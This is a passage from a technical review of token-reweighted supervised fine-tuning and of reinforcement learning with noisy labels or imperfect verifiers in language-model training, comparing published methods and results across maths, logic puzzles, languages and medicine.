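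To keep the product stable, PEAR clips each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. One very improbable token can therefore reduce the weights of earlier tokens by only 8%, but fifty in a row reduce them by 98%. Isolated rare tokens thus have little effect on the weights compared with long stretches of improbable tokens.

After the same GRPO training, PEAR gave higher average accuracy in mathematics than SFT on all four models in the main comparison. The gains were 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 4 on Qwen3-4B-Base, 6 on Qwen3-8B-Base, and 25 on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had already been trained on long reasoning but scored only 1% on AIME 2024 after SFT and GRPO, which suggests that SFT had damaged it. The 25-point gain may therefore partly reflect damage that PEAR avoided. PEAR also did better than DFT after reinforcement learning, in mathematics and on the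 logic puzzles.

The paper's comparison with a single-token ratio bears most directly on importance weighting. This version multiplies each token's loss by its own ratio $\Delta_t$, which is the per-token importance weight with the correct denominator. After GRPO, average accuracy in mathematics was as follows:

| Qwen3-Base size | SFT | Single-token ratio | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9% | 10% | 12% |
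| 1.7B | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| 4B | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| 8B | 36% | 30% | 41% |

Weighting by the single-token ratio scored below SFT on three of the four model sizes. The paper concludes that the weight has to account for what comes later. That may be right, but this version used the same clipping, which kept its weights between 0.92 and 1.35, close to SFT's weight of one. Such small changes seem unlikely to lower scores by five or six points. Variation between runs could be large enough to explain these losses, and it could then also explain some of PEAR's smaller gains, although PEAR's lead is consistent across model sizes.

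Other work supports the warning against choosing a starting point by its accuracy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) fine-tuned a model for different numbers of passes and then applied GRPO. Across three random seeds, higher accuracy before reinforcement learning correlated with a lower peak pass@10 during it (rank correlation −0.75), while higher entropy correlated with a higher peak (0.69). This held where long fine-tuning had made entropy collapse, and a set of DeepSeek models improved from every starting point. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for token weights, warning that aggressive reweighting can destroy the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

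PEAR needs the demonstrator's probabilities, which is a practical obstacle when a closed model wrote the solutions. Substituting another open model's probabilities worked well on the logic puzzles, where using Qwen3-32B's probabilities in place of Qwen3-8B's matched the original single-attempt accuracy. However, both models belong to the same family, and a model would be a much rougher substitute for a human author.

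## Reweighted fine-tuning on new facts and unfamiliar tasks

Weighting tokens by their probability works well in mathematics partly because the model can already do much of what the demonstrations show. When the demonstrations contain something the model lacks, the most important tokens are often improbable, so the weighting reduces their effect.

Wu and colleagues found this limit of DFT themselves when they fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a dataset of real users' factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing answers, which hinders learning when the model doesn't know the facts.

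Missing facts probably don't explain the whole gap. Most test questions in such a benchmark ask about facts that the training questions don't cover, so a model can't gain five points mainly by memorising the training answers. SFT more likely improved how the model retrieves facts it already had and puts them into the short form that the benchmark accepts. DFT apparently failed to produce even that improvement. (Its drop of 1.1 points below the untrained model is small enough to be chance.)

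### Puzzles, languages and medicine

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues also compared log loss with $-p$, the loss equivalent to DFT, on several tasks outside mathematics. The least familiar task was solving figfont puzzles, each showing a word drawn in keyboard characters. They trained four models on 40,000 puzzles and tested them on 20,000 others. The similarity scores below measure how closely an answer's spelling matches the correct word, with 100 for a perfect match.

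| Base model | Exact match, log loss | Exact match, $-p$ | Similarity, untrained | Similarity, log loss | Similarity, $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.1% | 0% | 41.9 | 44.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0% | 30.2 | 43.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 0% | 35.3 | 33.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0% | 44.9 | 82.5 | 10.2 |

The large gap in exact matches comes from Qwen2.5-7B alone, since log loss barely worked on the other three models. But training with $-p$ moved all four models' answers further from the correct word than they were before training.

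The feedback loop behind sharpening is a likely cause. A model that can't yet read the pictures can only reduce its loss by guessing letters that are common in the answers. Log loss still trains the model strongly on rare letters, but under $-p$ the model comes to put most of its probability on the most common letter. Once the correct letter has a probability of 0.0001, its weight is also 0.0001, so the model learns almost nothing from that example about which letter goes with the picture.

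Li and colleagues' measurements on the training data support this account. Minimising the loss $-p$ directly maximises the average probability of the training tokens, yet log loss achieved a higher average on the puzzles, so the poor test results of $-p$ don't come from overfitting. Li and colleagues also varied the exponent of the weight from 0.1 upwards, and the puzzle results were best at 0.1 and worsened rapidly towards 1. An exponent of 0.1 gives a token with probability 0.01 a weight of 0.63, close to the weight of 1 in SFT.

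Log loss also outperformed $-p$ on unfamiliar languages, but by a smaller margin. Li and colleagues trained two models on 95,000 examples in seven languages that the models had hardly seen in pretraining, including Telugu, Wolof and Zulu. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 7.1% to 16.1% with log loss and to 11.5% with $-p$. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.7% to 16.2% with log loss and to 13.3% with $-p$. Log loss gave higher accuracy in every language on both models, though by only 0.2 points for Wolof on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Both models started below that, so part of the improvement must come from learning to give a usable answer.

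The results for medicine fall in between. Li and colleagues trained four models on 23,000 medical reasoning examples and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. Log loss beat $-p$ by 1.7 points on a 3B LLaMA model, 1.3 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.1 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but trailed by 0.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With either loss, the fine-tuned models scored at least six points higher than they had before fine-tuning. Some individual benchmarks showed larger differences between the losses, which partly cancelled out in the averages. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, $-p$ led by 13 points on the medical questions in GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and trailed by 10 on one version of MedBullets, a set of clinical questions.

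Which loss works better can also depend on model size. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares two models' answers to general instructions, Qwen2.5 models trained with $-p$ won 41.0% of comparisons against models trained with log loss at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the shift to the larger models' better predictions. But they also used a learning rate 50 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, so size was not the only difference. They found a similar trend in mathematics, where they varied the rate only fivefold, which makes an effect of size more plausible.

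### Choosing a loss from the model's own probabilities

Li and colleagues suggest a test for choosing a loss that takes little compute. Before training, a developer runs the model over the demonstrations and averages the probabilities it gives to their tokens. The averages were 0.76 to 0.81 in mathematics, where $-p$ performed better, 0.50 to 0.59 in medicine, where the losses performed about equally, and 0.01 to 0.07 on the puzzles, where log loss performed better.

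The mean token probability is a reasonable first check, but it can hide the tokens that matter. Suppose an answer has 49 tokens of ordinary phrasing, each with probability 0.85, and one token that states a new fact, with probability 0.001. The mean is 0.83, which suggests training with $-p$, but $-p$ would give the only new token a weight of 0.001.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors cause a different problem. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, it assigns a high mean probability to demonstrations that repeat the misconception and a low one to those that correct it. The mean measures how well the model and the data agree, so it can't show which is right.

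Log loss can be better than $-p$ even when a model is capable and its predictions are mostly correct. On OpenBookQA, which has clean labels, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with log loss and 86.2% with $-p$, and the 14B model reached 95.0% and 93.4%. When the model disagreed with a label, the model was usually wrong, and log loss corrected more of these mistakes.

### What uniform weights do with new facts

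Log loss does better on unfamiliar tasks, but it has its own difficulties with new facts. In the best-known study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old, on questions about facts from Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the most probable answer and 16 sampled answers each time. If none of these answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

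The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, even though SFT weights examples equally and produces the largest gradients on improbable tokens. A single change, such as learning the expected form of an answer, can help with thousands of known facts at once, whereas each unknown fact needs its own change.

As the model eventually learned the unknown facts, it became worse at answering other questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a regression:

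$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$ terms are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers test accuracy by about four percentage points. The test facts did not appear in training, so Gekhman and colleagues treat wrong answers to them as hallucinations.

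In the most extreme case, they trained only on unknown facts. Accuracy on facts that the model had reliably known was 95.6% at the point where they would normally have stopped training, but fell to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. With the dataset's natural mixture, in which 36% of facts were unknown, it fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%. Stopping after five to ten passes avoided most of the harm, and at that point removing the unknown examples made almost no difference.

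A probability weight should have a similar effect to early stopping, because it further delays learning the facts that the model learns last. That might reduce hallucination, but only by leaving the new facts unlearned. Gekhman and colleagues used only the ordinary loss, so this remains a prediction. They also found that the most useful training examples were facts the model sometimes got right. Training on these alone gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right and 37.5% for unknown ones. *Gradual Learning* (2024) explores fine-tuning on such partially mastered knowledge.

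*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a more specific side effect of adding short, outlandish texts to the training data. Each text contained a surprising keyword, such as the colour "vermilion" in an unlikely setting. After training, the model called unrelated things vermilion, even where it had previously been confident of another answer. Of the many measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability best predicted this spread. Less probable keywords spread more, with a threshold at a probability of about 0.001.

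At that threshold, the keyword's logit gets a push of 0.999 under SFT and 0.001 under DFT. DFT would therefore prevent most of the unwanted spread, but also most of the learning. A more useful weight would reduce the spread more than the learning, and the correlation alone can't show whether such a weight exists. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly mixed different kinds of knowledge in one training set, and it separates the knowledge by type and task.

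### Adding entropy to the weight

Diao and colleagues turn their entropy signal into a weight. Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, divided by its maximum value:

$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\ln 20}$$

The weight is near zero where the model is confident and near one where it is unsure. The idea is that training a confident model to predict a different token damages what it already knows, while an unsure model has something to learn.

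Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, use entropy in nearly the opposite way. Their method, RankTuner, compares the demonstrated token's rank among the model's predictions with the rank one would expect for a token sampled from the model. If the model is confident and the demonstrated token still comes second, they regard this as an important mistake and raise its weight. If many tokens are plausible, they regard the choice as mostly wording. The rule multiplies the loss by

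$$S_t = \big(p_t\, s(H_t)\big)^{-K_t}$$

where $s(H_t)$ estimates the expected rank from the entropy, and $K_t$ shrinks towards zero when either rank is large. In mathematics they also multiply by $p_t$, as DFT does.

These are the weights for a token with probability 0.05 in two situations:

| Rest of the distribution | DFT | EAFT | RankTuner, mathematics | RankTuner, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
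| One rival token at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Nineteen other tokens at 0.05 each | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

EAFT gives the token 15 times as much weight when the model is unsure, while RankTuner gives it three times as much when the model is confident. If the model is confident in a wrong prediction of 204 and the demonstration corrects it, RankTuner speeds up the correction and EAFT slows it down. EAFT does better if the demonstration is wrong.

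Diao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 maths solutions written by a much larger model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They measured the models' average accuracy in maths and how much accuracy they lost on general benchmarks.

| Model | Maths: untrained | SFT | DFT | EAFT | General loss: SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
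| GLM4-9B-0414 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

Models trained with EAFT learned about as much mathematics as those trained with SFT and forgot less. DFT did worse than SFT in mathematics on all three models, despite its large gains on base models. Training examples from a familiar subject can still involve an unfamiliar skill. The 32B model gained 23 points from SFT, so the solutions it trained on, which came from a larger model, evidently contained a way of reasoning that it rarely used. It learned this way of reasoning more slowly with DFT.

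The evidence for Diao and colleagues' explanation of forgetting is mixed. Forgetting nearly disappeared when they dropped the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which is good evidence that these tokens cause forgetting under SFT. But DFT also gives such tokens almost no weight, and it caused more forgetting than SFT in two of the three models. Something else must cause forgetting under DFT, plausibly sharpening. All the training solutions had correct answers, so few of the tokens that caused forgetting under SFT can have been wrong answers.

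Yu and colleagues tested RankTuner by fine-tuning models on 10,000 maths demonstrations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy across five benchmarks was 23.4% with SFT, 24.0% with EAFT, 34.6% with DFT and 37.3% with RankTuner. Pass@16 was 53.8% with DFT and 63.3% with RankTuner, so RankTuner avoided much of DFT's narrowing. After the same maths training, accuracy on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, was 42.3% with SFT, 26.5% with DFT and 53.6% with RankTuner.

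They also inserted an irrelevant sentence into a tenth of 1,000 maths solutions and checked which tokens each signal ranked as most important. The top tenth of tokens by RankTuner's signal contained 26% of the inserted tokens, compared with 55% for entropy and 40% for low probability. RankTuner therefore did better than the other two signals but worse than a random choice, which would contain 10%. The comparison doesn't count against DFT, because DFT gives low-probability tokens less weight. An irrelevant sentence is also easier to detect than a wrong number, which may appear where the model is confident and RankTuner raises the weight.

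RankTuner also requires the developer to judge whether a task is familiar. Yu and colleagues include the factor $p_t$ for mathematics and leave it out for general tasks, a choice that the method might have made automatically.

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li and colleagues reduce the model's entropy after ordinary fine-tuning. They freeze the changes that SFT made and train small gates to weaken, strengthen or reverse each change so that the model's predictions become less uncertain. This beat DFT in mathematics by 1.9 to 6.1 points on three models. Their analysis of a choice between two answers shows that reducing uncertainty helps if the correct answer is already more likely, but otherwise makes the model more confident in the wrong one. The method therefore helps with a new fact only if SFT has already made that fact the most likely answer.

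### Giving more weight to unsolved problems

Some correct demonstrations are improbable only because the model would have worded the solution differently. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, detect this by letting the model try the problem. The model writes two answers, a checker marks them, and the demonstration's weight is the fraction marked wrong (0, 0.5 or 1). Training still uses only the demonstration.

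This weighting favours hard problems, whereas DFT favours easy tokens, but both rules come from the policy gradient. If a correct answer earns a reward of one and the baseline is the success rate $s$, correct answers together contribute in proportion to $s(1-s)$. The factor $s$ is the probability that the policy generates a correct answer, and $1-s$ is that answer's advantage. Wen and colleagues drop $s$, because the demonstration always supplies a correct answer, and keep the advantage as the weight. DFT has no baseline and uses the token's probability as the weight.

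Qwen3 base models were trained on 10,000 multiple-choice maths questions. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after SFT and 57.4% with the new importance weights. GRPO, with eight attempts per question instead of two, reached 59.4%. On the 0.6B model, SFT and the weighted version both scored 24.2%, while GRPO reached 36.2%. The importance weights mostly prevented SFT from harming the 1.7B model, which is useful but weaker evidence that they help a model learn something new.

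Multiple-choice questions also make the success rate less reliable. With four options, a model that only guesses has a 44% chance of getting at least one of two attempts right, which cuts the demonstration's weight by at least half. A wrong reference answer causes a worse problem. If the answer key lists 417 and the model correctly answers 204 every time, the checker marks every attempt wrong and the faulty demonstration keeps its full weight.

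### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes the training text rather than the importance weights, so that fewer tokens are improbable to the model. The model first tries each problem ten times, and a correct attempt replaces the demonstration. If all ten fail, the model reads the demonstration and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own way. If those attempts also fail, the original demonstration stays.

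Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of about 48,000 maths problems unaided and another 24% after reading the solution. The remaining 16% kept their original solutions. Rewriting the solutions raised average accuracy from 23.2% to 30.3% with SFT and from 36.6% to 42.0% with DFT. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the original solutions lowered accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%, while SFT on the rewritten ones raised it to 19.1%.

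The retold solutions come closest to separating new content from new wording, because they keep the reference answer while the model chooses the phrasing. With DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replacing only the demonstrations that had been retold raised accuracy to 38.4%, and replacing only those for problems that the model solved unaided raised it to 38.8%. But the retold solutions were still improbable, with an average log-probability of −259, compared with −281 for the demonstrations they replaced. For problems that the model solved unaided, the average rose from −184 to −83. On hard problems, either the retelling stayed close to the original or the difficult steps were improbable in any wording.

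Rewriting also preserves errors in the answer key. If the key lists 417 but the correct answer is 204, the procedure rejects correct solutions. It then shows the model the faulty solution and keeps a retelling only if it ends in 417. The result may be a wrong demonstration in more natural wording, which DFT would weight more heavily than the original.

### Datasets that mix new facts with errors

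Most of these experiments do not test the hardest case, in which the training data mixes facts the model has never seen with mistakes, and nothing marks which is which. A company's support transcripts or a set of specialist medical notes may contain many of both. Log loss succeeded on material that was unfamiliar but reliable. A program generated the figfont puzzles, so their answers are correct, and Gekhman and colleagues used facts from a curated database.

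None of the signals in this section would distinguish a true fact from a false one. Adding entropy doesn't help when both facts have the same probability and the same rival tokens. Success rates and rewriting both treat the reference answer as correct. To tell the facts apart, a method needs information from outside the single example, such as a second source or other demonstrations that agree or disagree with it.

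Gekhman and colleagues' design could provide a direct test. Experimenters could take facts that the model doesn't know, falsify a chosen share of them and train with each weighting rule. They could then count the true facts the model learned, the false facts it learned and the old facts it forgot. They would also need to vary how often each fact appears, because $-p$ favours a correct majority only if training lasts long enough for the new fact to become probable.

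This suggests starting with log loss and moving towards $-p$ once the new material has become reasonably probable. *Beyond Log Likelihood* proposes objectives that adapt during training as future work. Timing the switch would be difficult for facts that appear only once. By the time the model had learned a true one, it would probably have learned the false ones too, and switching to $-p$ would then give both a high weight.

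## Training on deliberately corrupted data

Most experiments that deliberately corrupt language models' training data use RLVR. A wrong demonstration in SFT trains the model directly on the error, but a wrong reference answer in RLVR rewards an error only if one of the model's samples matches it.

### Active and inactive labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the policy gives it zero probability and active if the policy can produce it. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer appears among the samples.

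Suppose a maths problem has a reference answer of 417, but the correct answer is 204. The policy writes eight answers, of which five are 204 and three are errors such as 212. None matches 417, so all eight rewards are zero and the problem contributes no gradient. The eight samples are wasted, but the model doesn't learn the incorrect reference answer.

Now suppose five answers are 204, two are 417 and one is 212. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. After GRPO's rescaling, each 417 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six answers has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes 417 more likely and penalizes the five correct solutions.

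How much RLVR protects the model therefore depends on how probable the error already is. If we treat the final answer as a single choice, these are the average pushes on the wrong answer's logit:

| Model's probability of the wrong answer | Chance that it appears in eight samples | SFT push | DFT push | GRPO push, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
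| 0.3 | 94% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

GRPO makes larger updates than DFT because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when only one or two samples match the label. An arbitrary number used as the label still has almost no effect under GRPO, but a mistake that the model already makes 30% of the time gets an update nearly 60% as large as it would under SFT. Correct labels are weighted the same way, so GRPO also learns very slowly from a right answer that the model rarely produces.

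### Scores at different noise rates

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 maths problems and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the labels. For inactive noise, they replaced the correct labels with strings the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced the label during training with a wrong answer the model had just given. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six maths benchmarks and 27.7 on three tests of other subjects.

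| Wrong labels | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The model gained 11 points in maths with 90% inactive noise, which left only 80 correct labels, but ended below its starting point with 90% active noise. At lower noise rates, maths scores differed little between the two kinds of noise. The difference was clearer in the other subjects, where scores were five to eight points lower with active noise than with inactive noise at rates of 30% to 70%.

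The experiment also showed that the harm comes late in training. Yang and colleagues checked the model's most common answer to each problem against the true answer. With half the labels actively wrong, accuracy on clean and corrupted problems rose at about the same pace early on, passing 60% on both, and the corrupted problems fell behind only later.

Their explanation is that problems share parameters, so learning to solve the clean ones also helps with the corrupted ones. They prove that the correct answers keep gaining on the wrong labels, provided they start out more probable and the share of wrong labels $\rho$ satisfies

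$$\rho < \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and corrupted problems, and $\gamma$ measures how much a step on a clean problem helps on a corrupted one. If $G_c = G_n$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is one third. Clean problems protect against corrupted ones in the same way that similar, correctly labelled examples protect against errors in supervised training.

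Yang and colleagues use the early period to correct labels. After a few passes, their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the samples has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over training so far. With 50% wrong labels, the method raised the average maths score from 35.5 to 41.9 under active noise and from 36.1 to 44.9 under inactive noise. Over 90% of the answers on the problems it selected were correct.

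That accuracy depends on the model being familiar with the subject. If the model confidently gives a wrong answer and almost never produces the correct label, the method can overwrite that label. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the model can already produce every correct answer.

Training only on examples with a small loss, a standard technique from classification that assumes these examples are clean, did much worse. It scored 18.1 under 50% active noise, below the untrained model. In RLVR, a small loss often means that all the samples were right or all were wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

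*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests active errors more directly. The labels came from the model's own majority vote, so every wrong label was an answer the model already favoured. Performance improved at first and then fell rapidly, while label accuracy declined. Masking only the wrong labels stabilised training, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse.

### Can a model learn from wholly wrong answers?

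In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues appeared to show that correct labels hardly matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers to problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by as much as 24 points, to within five points of the accuracy achieved by training on correct labels.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* disputes this result because many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, including eight in a random sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise two forms of the same expression as equivalent. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge and manual inspection removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

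When trained on the cleaned-up wrong answers instead of correct labels, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another maths competition. With a mix of right and wrong labels, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 at 100%.

The data was mislabelled, but that explains only part of the original finding. Removing the correct answers widened the gap on MATH-500 from about five points to nine, and the model trained only on wrong answers still beat the untrained one on first attempts. A format reward, given whenever the model put its answer in a box, right or wrong, worked as well as the wrong labels or slightly better, so most of the gain evidently didn't come from the labels.

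These labels were also strongly active because the model had written them itself. During training, its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. After training, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when allowed several attempts per problem.

The result for random integers is harder to reconcile with the idea that noise is inactive. Few samples should match a random number between 1 and 1000, yet training on these labels lowered the model's accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points, probably because accidental matches supply the only gradient. With 16 samples per problem, a single match gets an advantage of +3.9 and each of the other 15 samples gets −0.26, even if it is correct. Yang and colleagues used labels that were less likely to match, and some were always correct.

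Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models deteriorated in maths once 50% of the labels were corrupted, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward hardly changed with the noise rate, which suggests that it was memorising the labels whether or not they were correct. After more pretraining on maths and SFT on written reasoning, a Llama base model could also learn from noisy rewards. This supports the view that tolerance of wrong labels comes largely from what a model has already learned.

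Studies of random rewards support the same conclusion. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a coin toss decides each reward, so the reward contains no information about correctness. Training on strings of random tokens still produced sharply different results depending on whether they came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results also depended on the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. It also discusses the possibility that Qwen2.5-Math saw material close to the MATH benchmark in pretraining. Because of this possibility, that model's gains on MATH-500 are weak evidence of learning from bad labels. The retraining with verified errors partly avoided this problem by including competitions held after the model's release.

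Better algorithms did not make up for the errors either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compared ordinary GRPO with five variants on data with half the labels wrong. Three of the variants change how clipping removes gradients after large probability changes. None gained more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

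Human errors had a similar effect. Of 600 database queries in the BIRD training set, 372 were wrong. Correcting them improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five large models. This is the most practically relevant result in the dispute because the errors were unintentional.

### Random mistakes by the checker

A checker can misjudge answers even when the reference answer is right. Its false-positive rate $\rho_+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\rho_-$ is the share of right answers it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and one accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on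 MATH-500.

If the mistakes are random, a right answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho_-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how GRPO changes the total probability $w$ of wrong answers to a problem. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong kind of answer, it follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

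where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. Learning therefore reverses when the two error rates add up to more than one.

The formula also applies when the answer key is wrong. If the key wrongly lists 417, the checker rejects every correct answer, so $\rho_-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-\rho_+$. On that problem, $J$ is zero if the label is inactive and negative if it is active.

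Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the results of the unit tests at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each score is an average over five runs:

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
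| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The reversal occurs where the theory predicts, but the decline in the last row is far more severe than predicted. A $J$ of −0.1 should produce a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all of its performance. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and marks as wrong. That would make $J$ more negative than they intended.

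False positives harm learning more than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this to the predicted speeds late in training, but those are higher for the run with no false negatives, which did worse. The predicted speeds early in training fit the result better. Suppose the checker makes either 30% false positives or 30% false negatives, so that $J$ is 0.7. If the model gives the right answer half the time, the formula predicts that either kind of error slows learning to 73% of its normal speed. If the model is right 1% of the time, the formula predicts 84% of normal speed with false negatives and only 15% with false positives. When almost every sample is wrong, false positives create many undeserved rewards, which widen the spread of rewards that GRPO divides by. Randomly accepting wrong answers is therefore especially bad for learning rare correct ones.

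The threshold doesn't fully predict how much noise a model will tolerate. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4.

Rad and colleagues also predict that any checker with a positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. They stopped after two passes through the data, so this remains a prediction. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove a less optimistic result for training with a KL penalty towards the starting model. If the starting success rate is $p_0$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, training settles at

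$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(p^*)}\right)}$$

where $\sigma(p^*)$ is again the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With $p_0 = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, a perfect checker leads to a success rate of 68%. A checker with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives leads to 41%.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.01$, for which the formula gives more than 99.99% in both cases. Yet Llama-3.2-1B scored only 35.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when trained with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, compared with 65.7% when trained with correct rewards. Slow or unstable training is a more plausible cause of that gap than a lower end point.

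These runs did not use clipping, which was tested separately in short runs of 50 steps. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B scored 51.3% without clipping, 57.0% with the usual PPO range and 50.3% with a very tight range. The test included no comparison with correct rewards, so the gain may come from steadier training in general rather than from resistance to noise. The gain is compatible with the failure of the five GRPO variants, because they started from an algorithm that already used clipping.

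### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can undo their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. But the denominator shrinks as the noise grows, which magnifies random variation and any mistake in the estimated rates.

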